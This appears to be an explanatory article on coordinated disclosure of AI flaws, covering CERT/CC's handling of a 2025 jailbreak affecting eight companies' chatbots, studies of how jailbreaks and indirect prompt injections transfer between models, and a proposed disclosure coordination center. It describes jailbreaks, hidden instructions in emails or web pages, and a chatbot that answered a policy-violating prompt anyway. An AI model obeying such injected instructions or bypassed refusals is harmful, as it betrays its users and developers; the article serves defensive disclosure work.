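# Shared coordination centers and flaw databases for AI vulnerabilities

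## Why one flaw report may concern many AI developers

Shared coordination centers and flaw databases collect reports of faults in AI systems and pass them to the people who can act on them. Some already operate, others are only planned, and most borrow their methods from ordinary computer security. The case for them is that a fault found in one company's AI model is often present in several other companies' models.

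A researcher who discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot answer questions its developer trained it to refuse, may find that it also works on other companies' chatbots. She then has to decide whom to tell. If she writes to one company, it may fix its own product and tell nobody else. If she writes to all of them, she has to find the right address and fill in a form for each. If she posts the prompt online, every developer can see it, but so can anyone who wants to misuse it.

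In early 2025, two people each reported a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a vulnerability-handling office at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists services from eight companies as vulnerable to the first jailbreak and services from seven as vulnerable to the second. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every service.

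Many researchers report the flaws they find to no one, or to only one developer, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel). Researchers who had found flaws that affected several developers asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to send them, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). *FLARE-AI* also found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

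### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

The terms matter because each body accepts some kinds of report and rejects others. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. "Flaw" is the broadest term, and it requires neither malice nor harm. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

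Hazard and vulnerability have identical definitions, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second, generally to mean something an adversary could exploit. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues) includes the adversary in its definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. It also uses a looser sense of incident, taken from cybersecurity, which includes events that only *potentially* endanger a system. A near miss may therefore count as an incident in one database and not in another.

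A jailbreak is a flaw because it gets around a policy the developer set, and a vulnerability because someone can exploit it. It becomes an incident when someone uses it to do something like write phishing emails. The line between vulnerability and incident is not entirely clear, since strictly a researcher's own test also produces output that violates a policy. Developers don't always accept the vulnerability label. DeepSeek, the only company to send a statement for the 2025 notice, called the first jailbreak a traditional jailbreak attack and denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC recorded the company's status for that jailbreak as "Not Affected", on the same page that names DeepSeek among the affected services.

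Biased output can do damage without an attack. If a model that ranks job applicants consistently marks down one group, the bias is a hazard, and it is also a flaw because it breaks at least an implicit policy. It becomes an incident when an employer acts on the ranking.

When a model misjudges a job applicant, switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions with human ratings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The paper also simulated a market of 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When every firm picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had instead ranked applicants by its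 own lottery, the figure would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. Some of that gap surely arises because models correctly rate the same candidates as poor fits, so it doesn't measure bias. But it does suggest that a hiring flaw found in one model is worth checking for in others, and a body that takes only security reports would not accept a report of such a flaw.

The third case is a bug in model-serving software, the programs that run a trained model and return its answers to users. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw that could let outsiders run their own code on the servers. The account comes from Oligo, a security firm that sells protection against such bugs. The flaw is a conventional software vulnerability, and most of the bugs in the affected projects received CVE identifiers, the public serial numbers for software vulnerabilities. It also seems to be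 typical. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 security advisories for packages related to language models and finds the usual weaknesses, most often code injection, and none peculiar to language models.

People easily confuse flaws *in* AI with software flaws found *with* AI. When an AI tool finds a bug in a web browser's code, that bug is an ordinary software vulnerability, and the browser's maintainers can locate the faulty lines and write a patch. Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse, deals with software flaws found with AI, while other planned or existing bodies deal with the behavior of AI systems themselves. The serving-software bug falls between these two categories because it affects an AI system but needs a conventional patch, whether a person or an AI tool found it.

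A flaw in a model's behavior may not come from a faulty line of code that a developer can change. Bieringer and colleagues point out that attackers exploit models through the data they receive, that one weakness may allow hundreds of variations of an attack, and that tracing the cause to particular training data or reused parameters can be impossible. A developer can make an attack less likely to succeed without ever eliminating the weakness. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder usually keeps quiet for an agreed period while the vendor prepares a fix.

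### Why flaws transfer

A flaw is transferable if it appears in models from more than one developer. This happens partly because developers train their models on much the same public text and then adjust them by similar methods, usually by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

Models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs are more informative. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same base architecture.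 It was also higher for more accurate models, even across companies. If that pattern holds, the best models may be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar architecture. These correlations are not enough on their own to show that the models share flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome and all three models face the same outcome. An unexpected event pushes all three errors in the same direction.

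In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) from three families. They measured similarity using 10,000 ordinary, harmless prompts. For each prompt, they identified the 100 others that a model represented internally as most similar, then checked how much two models' lists overlapped. The greater the overlap, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity alone can't explain why jailbreaks transfer.

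Flaws can also spread more directly, through a shared base model. Companies often take an existing open-weight model and train it further for their own product. Bieringer and colleagues, for example, mention medical applications built on Meta's Llama. The product may inherit the original model's flaws, and the company may not know.

Code also spreads from one developer to another. Lumelsky traced the serving-software bug through projects from Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and the open-source vLLM and SGLang communities, and found that programmers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line. Meta patched its version in October 2024 and Modular in June 2025. As of November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and a Microsoft research project had no fix.

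These routes lead to different amounts of work. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure among several parties, distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products include the same component, so one vendor writes the fix and the rest install it. In a horizontal chain, many vendors have the same weakness in separate products, and each must write its own fix. CERT/CC considers horizontal cases harder to handle but rare in ordinary software. A jailbreak that works on eight companies' models is a horizontal case, and such cases may not be rare in AI.

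### How far attacks carry

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest direct measurement. The security company Gray Swan conducted the study with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. It tested attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

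Attack success ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model transferred far better than those that had beaten the least resistant. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44 to 81 percent of tries against each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier competition.

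The percentages warrant caution because every rerun attack had already succeeded on at least one model, the reruns included the model each attack came from, and the sample of 44 is small. Competitors could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model to another, which may inflate the apparent transfer. The rates also change as developers release new models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable to 45 percent of the attacks and Gemini 3 Pro to 16 percent.

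An attack that works on one AI model doesn't always work on others. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make payments they shouldn't. At the middle difficulty levels, it replayed the same 2,809 attacks against 14 models. Only 83 worked on any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one, and none worked on more than five. A center that forwarded every report to every developer would therefore sometimes waste a lot of their time, so someone has to check which models a flaw affects.

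Because the pattern is lopsided, the reports other developers most need may be those about the most resistant model, and these go first to a competitor. Even in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. They gave the full set only to the two government institutes, though they offered to test models against the whole benchmark on request.

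### Five jobs for a shared body

A shared body might do any of five jobs, and they make a useful yardstick for comparing one body with another.

Intake means accepting reports through a channel that finders can locate and use. Validation means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and which systems have it. Validating an AI flaw takes repeated tries because the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears. Routing means delivering the report to every party that needs to act. Keeping a public record means publishing a lasting entry that others can search and cite. Issuing advice means telling the people who use or operate the affected systems what to do.

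For ordinary software, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST, assigns a coordinating body to receive each report, triage it, identify the vulnerable system, verify the problem and decide whether to publish an advisory. Under these guidelines, responsibility for each vulnerability should rest with one particular system and one office. A transferable AI flaw, however, has a responsible office at every affected developer, so routing reports matters much more for AI.

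Few bodies do all five jobs. The table shows which jobs each of four types usually does: a database; an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which organizations in one sector exchange threat information; a coordinator, which manages a report from receipt to publication; and a clearinghouse, which merges findings from many sources and ranks them.

| Body | Intake | Validation | Routing | Public record | Advice |
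|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Often | Varies | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| ISAC | From members | Varies | To members | Rarely | To members |
| Coordinator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Often |
| Clearinghouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies |

### The arithmetic of a hub

The basic argument for a central body is that it reduces the number of reporting channels. If each of 20 finders may need to reach each of 12 developers, they need 20 × 12, or 240, separate channels. If everyone goes through a central body instead, each finder and developer needs only one channel, for a total of 20 + 12, or 32. A thirteenth developer would add 20 channels without the central body, but only one with it.

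The figure of 240 excludes communication among the developers or among the finders. CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* gives the number of channels in a group where everyone may talk to everyone as (N² − N)/2 for N participants, which is 496 for these 32 people and companies. Between finders and developers, 240 is the maximum, since a flaw that affects two developers needs only two messages. The hub doesn't reduce the number of messages for a single report, because the finder sends one message to the hub, which then sends the 12 that the finder would otherwise have sent.

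Counting channels also assumes that a report sent through each one leads to something useful. Finders have to trust the hub with unpublished flaws, and developers have to trust it enough to answer. CERT/CC attributes success in these cases more to human communication and organization than to technical detail. When CERT/CC published its notice on the 2025 jailbreaks, six of the seven companies in the vendor list had sent no statement.

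Coordination can also cause delays. A hub that handles every conversation itself can become a bottleneck, and a developer with a fix ready may have to wait while others finish theirs. The notices about the 2025 jailbreaks went out between March 6 and April 8, so the last company heard about a month after the first. A single shared discussion is faster, though in CERT/CC's experience it can make agreement harder to reach.

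A hub is also a single point of failure. CERT/CC describes its own online platform that way, and acknowledges that it can't coordinate effectively when the platform is down. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaw reports could also attract attackers looking for unfixed vulnerabilities.

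## The CERT Coordination Center and its handling of AI flaws

CERT/CC, which published the 2025 jailbreak notice, had coordinated fixes for ordinary software for decades before it received its first chatbot prompt. It used the same procedure for the prompts, although some steps suited them better than others.

### Origins and funding

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators had no common place to exchange warnings and fixes, so the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The SEI (2023) calls CERT/CC the world's first computer security incident response team.

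The US government still funds CERT/CC. Its public notes and reporting form carry the line "Sponsored by CISA", the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The SEI is a federally funded research center sponsored by the Department of Defense. The two departments' funding can overlap. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) credits Homeland Security with funding that report under the SEI's defense contract.

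### How a case moves through VINCE

CERT/CC long relied on encrypted email to run its cases. In 2020 it began moving them to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website where everyone involved in a case can read and post. CERT/CC (2020) told vendors that email would still work, but with a lower level of service.

A researcher with a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots would start by filling out CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. She would give the product's name and version, describe the flaw, and explain what an attacker needs and gains. She can use a pseudonym. The form suits packaged software better than chatbots because a developer can change a hosted model without changing its public name. It also has no question about how often the attack works.

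A finder's report is "pending" while CERT/CC's coordinators check it and send her questions. They can turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. A long list of affected vendors counts in her favor, because CERT/CC recommends involving a coordinator when a finder doubts that she can notify and manage all the vendors herself.

If the coordinators accept the case, they contact the vendors and add each one to a shared discussion. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a guide to VINCE, participants see the names of the coordinators, reporters and vendors in the case, a pinned summary, the documents and everyone's posts. Competing vendors therefore read the same thread. Private messages go only to the coordinators. A vendor that hears of a case from someone else can ask to join.

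For each flaw, a vendor sets its own status to affected, unaffected or unknown, and may add a statement. The coordinators approve both before publication, but under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* they won't withhold a vendor's information merely because they disagree with it. This probably explains why the 2025 notice lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected".

CERT/CC (2000) announced the embargo rule it still follows, which is to publish a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. In its guide for reporters, it counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which can be later. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard for a large organization to meet, but it thinks that without a deadline, finders feel they have to publish on their own to force a vendor to act. It shortens the period when a flaw is being actively exploited and lengthens it when a fix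 requires hard changes, such as a new technical standard.

The embargo depends more on trust than on enforcement. CERT/CC has the final say over its own publication, but the researcher can publish at any time. Before the deadline, CERT/CC may also share the details with parties other than the affected vendors, including outside experts, its sponsors, operators of critical infrastructure and vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable.

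One or two weeks before publication, the coordinators show the participants a draft of the public advisory, which CERT/CC calls a vulnerability note. If the flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier, the vendor assigns one when it has the authority, and otherwise CERT/CC does. The record then goes to the public CVE list and on to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends it a reminder, tries to warn companies that build on its product, and publishes anyway.

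### What the move to VINCE-NT changes

On September 17, 2026, CISA opened its own platform, VINCE-NT (for "New Technology"). CERT/CC built and hosted the original with CISA's sponsorship, but CISA's disclosure team owns and manages the new one, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). CISA promises a simpler form, better triage, automated publishing and stronger support for cases with many parties. French asked the agency for details of the automation and security improvements but had received no answer by the time *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) was published.

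French writes that VINCE-NT will replace VINCE, but according to CERT/CC's form, users may still contact CERT/CC and use the old portal. Since November 17, 2026, anyone who expects CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. CISA planned to move its active cases to VINCE-NT and leave closed ones in VINCE.

A team at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, also supports CISA's disclosure work, so the agency doesn't depend on CERT/CC for all its casework. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts search existing CVE identifiers, old cases and publications to make sure that a finding is new, then open a case and put the finder in touch with the vendor. The CVE search would miss a previously reported jailbreak that has no CVE identifier.

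VINCE-NT also renames vendors "suppliers", products "components" and finders "reporters". Its entries on who is affected will follow the formats of CVE records and the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard for machine-readable advisories. CISA calls these formats more specific and formal than the old vendor entries.

CISA's description of the platform's purpose may be the most important part for AI flaws. French quotes the agency as saying VINCE-NT serves people addressing "vulnerabilities which may receive a CVE ID". A bug in model-serving software clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether a jailbreak does, and CERT/CC assigned no identifier to either of the 2025 jailbreaks. CISA hasn't said it will refuse such reports, but for now someone who finds a jailbreak probably has a better chance of getting CERT/CC's attention than CISA's.

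### A model of good and bad disclosures

How would anyone tell whether a coordinator had handled a case well? Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC proposed an answer in 2021, in *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Their model reduces a case to six events and judges it by the order in which they happen:

- **Vendor aware:** the vendor knows of the flaw, however it found out.
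- **Fix ready:** the vendor has a fix that someone could install.
- **Fix deployed:** the fix is in place on the affected systems.
- **Public aware:** the public knows of the flaw.
- **Exploit public:** someone has published the method of attack in enough detail for others to reproduce it.
- **Attacks observed:** there is evidence that someone has used the flaw in an attack.

Six events can occur in 6! = 720 orders. Only one in six of these, or 120, is possible, because a vendor has to know of a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and has to prepare the fix before anyone can deploy it. CERT/CC also assumes that if the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterward, and that if someone publishes an exploit for a flaw the public doesn't know about, the public becomes aware of the flaw at once. This leaves the 70 possible histories that CERT/CC lists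 in *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*.

CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* sets out 12 preferences for the order of events in a flaw's history, each for one event to come before another, so that defenders stay ahead. Only one history satisfies all 12. In it, the vendor learns of the flaw, prepares a fix and deploys it before the public learns of the flaw, then an exploit becomes public, and then attacks occur. In the worst history, which satisfies none of the preferences, attacks come first, then a public exploit, and the vendor learns of the flaw at the same time as everyone else.

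Some of these outcomes are likely to happen by luck, so the model includes a baseline for a process with no skill, in which every event that could happen next is equally likely. The table, based on CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*, gives the baseline chance that the event on the left comes before the event at the top. Its 12 figures correspond to the 12 preferences.

| | Public aware | Exploit public | Attacks observed |
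|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| Fix ready | 11% | 33% | 38% |
| Fix deployed | 4% | 17% | 19% |
| Public aware | – | 50% | 67% |
| Exploit public | – | – | 50% |

The left-hand column can be derived without counting attacks, which can happen at any time without affecting the result. That leaves three equally likely events that could come next. The vendor takes its next step, the public finds out, or someone publishes an exploit, in which case the public finds out anyway. The vendor therefore has a one in three chance of learning of the flaw before the public does. Its chance of also having a fix ready by then is 1 in 9, and its chance of having deployed that fix is 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. By the same method, the perfect history has a probability of 1 in 384 and the worst 1 in 12, so by chance alone the worst outcome is 32 times as likely as the best.

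An organization shows skill to the extent that it beats the rates expected by luck. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew of the flaw for 2,610 of the 2,694 vulnerabilities it patched between 2017 and 2020. That is 97 percent, compared with the 11 percent expected by luck. The comparison somewhat favors Microsoft, since it covers only flaws the company patched, and a large security team should easily do better than chance.

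The model also gives a fix that arrives a week before the first attack the same score as one that arrives three months before, as CERT/CC's *Limitations and Future Work* acknowledges. It doesn't weight vendors by their number of users either. If five of 15 vendors protect 95 percent of all users and the other ten do badly, the case scores poorly even though most people are safe. This matters for chatbots, where a few companies have most of the users.

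Householder later built the six events into Vultron, a proposed protocol that would let organizations with different case-tracking systems work on the same case. It combines the case model with rules for handling reports and for agreeing to and ending embargoes. CERT/CC had seen the need by 2020, when it told vendors that coordinating through many separate web platforms would not scale well. It now has this problem with its own cases, because VINCE and VINCE-NT are running side by side.

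### Which events make sense for a jailbreak

CERT/CC's coordination process is based on the assumption that a vendor can fix a flaw permanently. This is rarely true of flaws in an AI model's behavior, so each event needs checking.

Vendor awareness is easy to apply to AI flaws because each company either has or hasn't received the report, and the date is recorded separately for each. Public awareness is nearly as clear, but its effect is harsher when the same flaw affects several companies' models. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* tracks each vendor separately from awareness to deployment of a fix, but all vendors share one public state. If one company's users start discussing such a jailbreak, the embargo is effectively over for every other company, including any that hasn't yet heard of it.

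With AI flaws, it is harder to inform the public without also publishing an exploit. An advisory about a memory bug can name the faulty component without including working attack code, but a plain description of a jailbreak may be most of the attack. A coordinator can withhold the exact wording, but public awareness and a public exploit still tend to happen together, so the preference for awareness *before* an exploit has much less practical effect.

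Attacks are difficult to observe. The developer of a hosted chatbot can search its logs, but a curious user testing a prompt may look the same in them as someone with a real use for the answer. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer has no logs. Some flaws also involve no attacker. If an AI model gives lower scores to one group of job applicants, that flaw will never have a public exploit or an observed attack. Its history therefore remains incomplete, because the six-event model requires every event to occur.

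"Fix ready" causes the most trouble, because a developer can often only make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose retraining cuts the success rate from 60 percent to 5 percent per attempt. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts still has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

A coordinator could call a jailbreak fixed when it fails in an agreed share of repeated tests. CERT/CC already suggests a similar threshold for deployment, which is gradual in practice. An organization might count a fix as deployed once it has reached 80 percent of the vulnerable systems it knows about. For jailbreaks, somebody would have to choose the threshold and rerun the tests on every new release, because retraining can bring an old weakness back. CERT/CC's model can't record the weakness returning, because each event in it can happen only once.

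How hard it is to deploy a fix depends on who runs the AI model. Users have to install fixes for most software themselves, so CERT/CC calls it "a rare engineering feat" to get a fix onto their machines before the public hears of the flaw. A company that hosts its own chatbot can change the service directly. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes that a ready fix for hosted software in general can go live without any public announcement. Deployment, the hardest item on the list, therefore becomes one of the easier ones for hosted models, provided the developer has an effective fix. It is hard for an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, because the developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

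For a jailbreak, an outsider can thus date with much confidence only when the vendor learned of it and when the public did. The public record of the 2025 case gives dates only for these two events.

### The 2025 jailbreak case

CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#667211, which covers two jailbreaks, on April 25, 2025, and last revised it four days later. It credits David Kuszmar with reporting one of the jailbreaks and Jacob Liddle the other.

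| Company | Notified | Days until publication | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | None |

The earliest notices went out 50 days before publication, close to the usual 45. X had little more than two weeks' notice. The note does not include the dates when Kuszmar and Liddle first wrote to CERT/CC, so the full time from report to publication is unknown.

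Oddly, CERT/CC's note records no contact with Microsoft, although it lists Microsoft's Copilot among the services affected by both jailbreaks. CERT/CC doesn't explain the omission. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so the coordinators may have expected a change at OpenAI to carry over to Copilot, or they may have contacted Microsoft without recording it.

DeepSeek took three weeks to answer. It disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability of its architecture and said that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received, rather than leaked them. This kind of dispute rarely comes up with ordinary software. A chatbot can make up a convincing secret, so a coordinator can't tell from confidential-looking output alone whether anything has leaked. DeepSeek promised to keep improving its model's protections but mentioned no specific change.

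CERT/CC says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it doesn't name them, and the only statement on the page is DeepSeek's. Other companies may have replied privately. Readers can't tell from the page which services changed, when, or whether anyone retried the attack afterward.

The case clearly meets only one of the 12 preferences. Seven companies heard about the flaw before the public did, though this is uncertain for Microsoft. Six other preferences involve a fix, and the note gives no date for one. Three concern attacks, for which the note has no entry. The last two depend on whether the published description counts as an exploit.

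The note is also hard for automated tools to find. CERT/CC publishes a machine-readable copy, but its list of CVE identifiers is empty and every severity score field is blank. Security teams often track flaws by CVE identifier, so their tools would have missed this one. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which is one of its usual grounds for declining a case. It saw a greater risk in the same weakness appearing across so many services, which may be why it took the case.

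An earlier case with a single vendor went more smoothly. Kuszmar had also reported a jailbreak of ChatGPT, which CERT/CC described in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published the note 45 days later, on January 30, 2025. Its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times and found that ChatGPT removed the offending prompt for violating its policies, then answered it anyway. According to the note, which includes a comment from an OpenAI spokesperson, OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. The note on the eight companies' services has neither an account of CERT/CC's own tests nor a fix attributed to a named company, the two things a coordinator could most usefully add when so many services are involved.

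CERT/CC's other AI notes from early 2025 concern software. They include a flaw in PandasAI, a tool for questioning data in plain language, and several in PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models. It is unclear whether CERT/CC has since published another note on a jailbreak that affects several companies, but it has continued to handle ordinary cases with many vendors. In November 2026 it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), about programs that overlook alternative spellings of a file name. Several vendors had assigned CVE identifiers and issued patches for that flaw, so the procedure suited this horizontal case.

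### The AI Security Incident Response Team

In November 2023, before any of these notes appeared, the SEI announced the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), whose remit ranges from consumer and business systems to critical infrastructure and defense. At the time, Carnegie Mellon University quoted Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director, as saying that the institute's research showed the need for "a coordination center in the AI ecosystem".

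The team handles more than jailbreaks. In the introduction to its podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), the SEI lists three threats to national assets: conventional cyberattacks, attacks on machine learning itself, and attacks that combine them. In a combined attack, someone might break into a server by conventional means to tamper with the model it runs. Understanding the whole attack would require knowledge of both software security and machine learning.

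In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, published in July 2026, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, observes that people who report a flaw in one model may not check whether other vendors, or the companies that build on their models, have the same weakness. In many software cases, the person who reports a flaw also lists the affected companies. If McIlvenny is right, a coordinator handling AI flaws can't wait for such a list and has to test other models itself.

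McIlvenny doesn't think AI needs a completely separate system. She wants AI researchers to learn the methods of security work and change them where necessary. She expects her colleagues to issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for AI flaws, so that every affected vendor, integrator and user hears of them. Her own example suggests this process may need to change, since the 2025 jailbreaks got a note but no identifiers, and the note has no entry for one affected company.

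It is difficult to judge how much AISIRT has done, because Carnegie Mellon's 2026 account doesn't give the number of reports the team has received or cases it has closed, and the 2025 jailbreak note doesn't mention the team. AISIRT's clearest current task is to work with CERT/CC to review the reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, a form that sends one report to many recipients, and to arrange disclosure where a report warrants it. CERT/CC still runs VINCE, but CISA, which has paid for CERT/CC's work, now handles its own cases on VINCE-NT. CISA opened that platform two months after Carnegie Mellon announced the link between FLARE-AI and VINCE.

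## The 2025 proposal for an AI disclosure coordination center

FLARE-AI grew out of a larger proposal made in March 2025, when 34 computer scientists, lawyers and security specialists called for a new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to pass reports of AI flaws to everyone who might need to act on them. They made the case in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. CERT/CC deals with security problems, but the center would also take reports of bias, bad mental health advice and other failures that can happen without an attacker.

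### Who proposed it

The authors came from 24 organizations. Many worked at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Princeton. Others came from Google, Microsoft and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, or from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws. The nonprofits included Thorn, which works on child safety, and the Knight First Amendment Institute. McIlvenny of AISIRT was a co-author. The list of organizations in Longpre and Appel doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, three companies that would receive many of the center's reports.

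The paper followed an online workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held on October 28, 2024. Nine of the 12 speakers became co-authors. One was Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind. He had started out testing ordinary software, which has rules for whom to tell about a flaw and when. He said his procedure in AI was to write a paper and put it online. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) gives his example of a flaw in a model's API, the interface through which other companies build the model into their products. Such a flaw affects the developer and all of those companies, and he didn't know which of them to notify.

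### Standard reports and safe harbors

The center is one of three recommendations and depends on the other two. Finders would fill out a standard AI Flaw Report, which identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. The report would also include tags that help recipients set priorities.

The proposal also calls for every developer to run a disclosure program with a safe harbor. A company's terms of service may ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, which are normal parts of testing. Under a safe harbor, the company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken its rules for testing. Those rules would require researchers to avoid harming users or violating their privacy, and to report flaws responsibly. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*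 (2025) adds a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers from punitive account bans. Researchers who need an account to do their work may be more likely to face a ban than legal action.

A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who tries one prompt on five companies' chatbots needs a safe harbor from each, and the center couldn't grant them on the companies' behalf. Existing law doesn't fill this gap. At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing legal protections cover security testing, and argued that laws should also explicitly cover tests for bias, toxicity and other harmful output.

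In a talk also called *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that Google alone had paid about $12 million in a year to people who found problems in its software. He said researchers had no comparable rewards for finding AI flaws outside traditional security, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer some bounties.

### How the center would route a report

Longpre and Appel list the possible recipients of the center's reports: data providers, system developers, model hubs and hosting services, app developers, distribution platforms, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. Few reports would need to go to all of them, so the center would use subscriptions to choose who receives each one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how this would work, crediting the position paper. Meta might subscribe to the tag "Llama 3.3",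 for example, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". In the simplest version, a report goes to everyone who subscribes to at least one of its tags.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes Llama 3.3 write ransomware, and the same prompt works on a second company's chatbot. Her report would have a tag for each model and one for cybersecurity. Meta would receive it through the Llama tag, the second company through its own model's tag, and the agency through the cybersecurity tag. A startup that had built a coding assistant on Llama 3.3 could also subscribe to the Llama tag. The center wouldn't need to know in advance that the startup used Llama, which helps because companies often build general-purpose models into products without telling the public.

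The prompt may also work on a third company's chatbot that the researcher never tried. The report would have no tag for that chatbot, so the third company would not be notified. The center could test other models itself, which costs money, or companies could subscribe to a broad tag such as "jailbreak", which would bring them many reports that don't concern them.

Subscriptions also raise a security problem. A criminal could ask to subscribe to updates on "Llama 3.3" as easily as a startup could, so the center would have to vet subscribers before sending them details of unfixed flaws. The center could easily confirm that Meta develops Llama, but checking that an unknown company has built something on it would be much harder.

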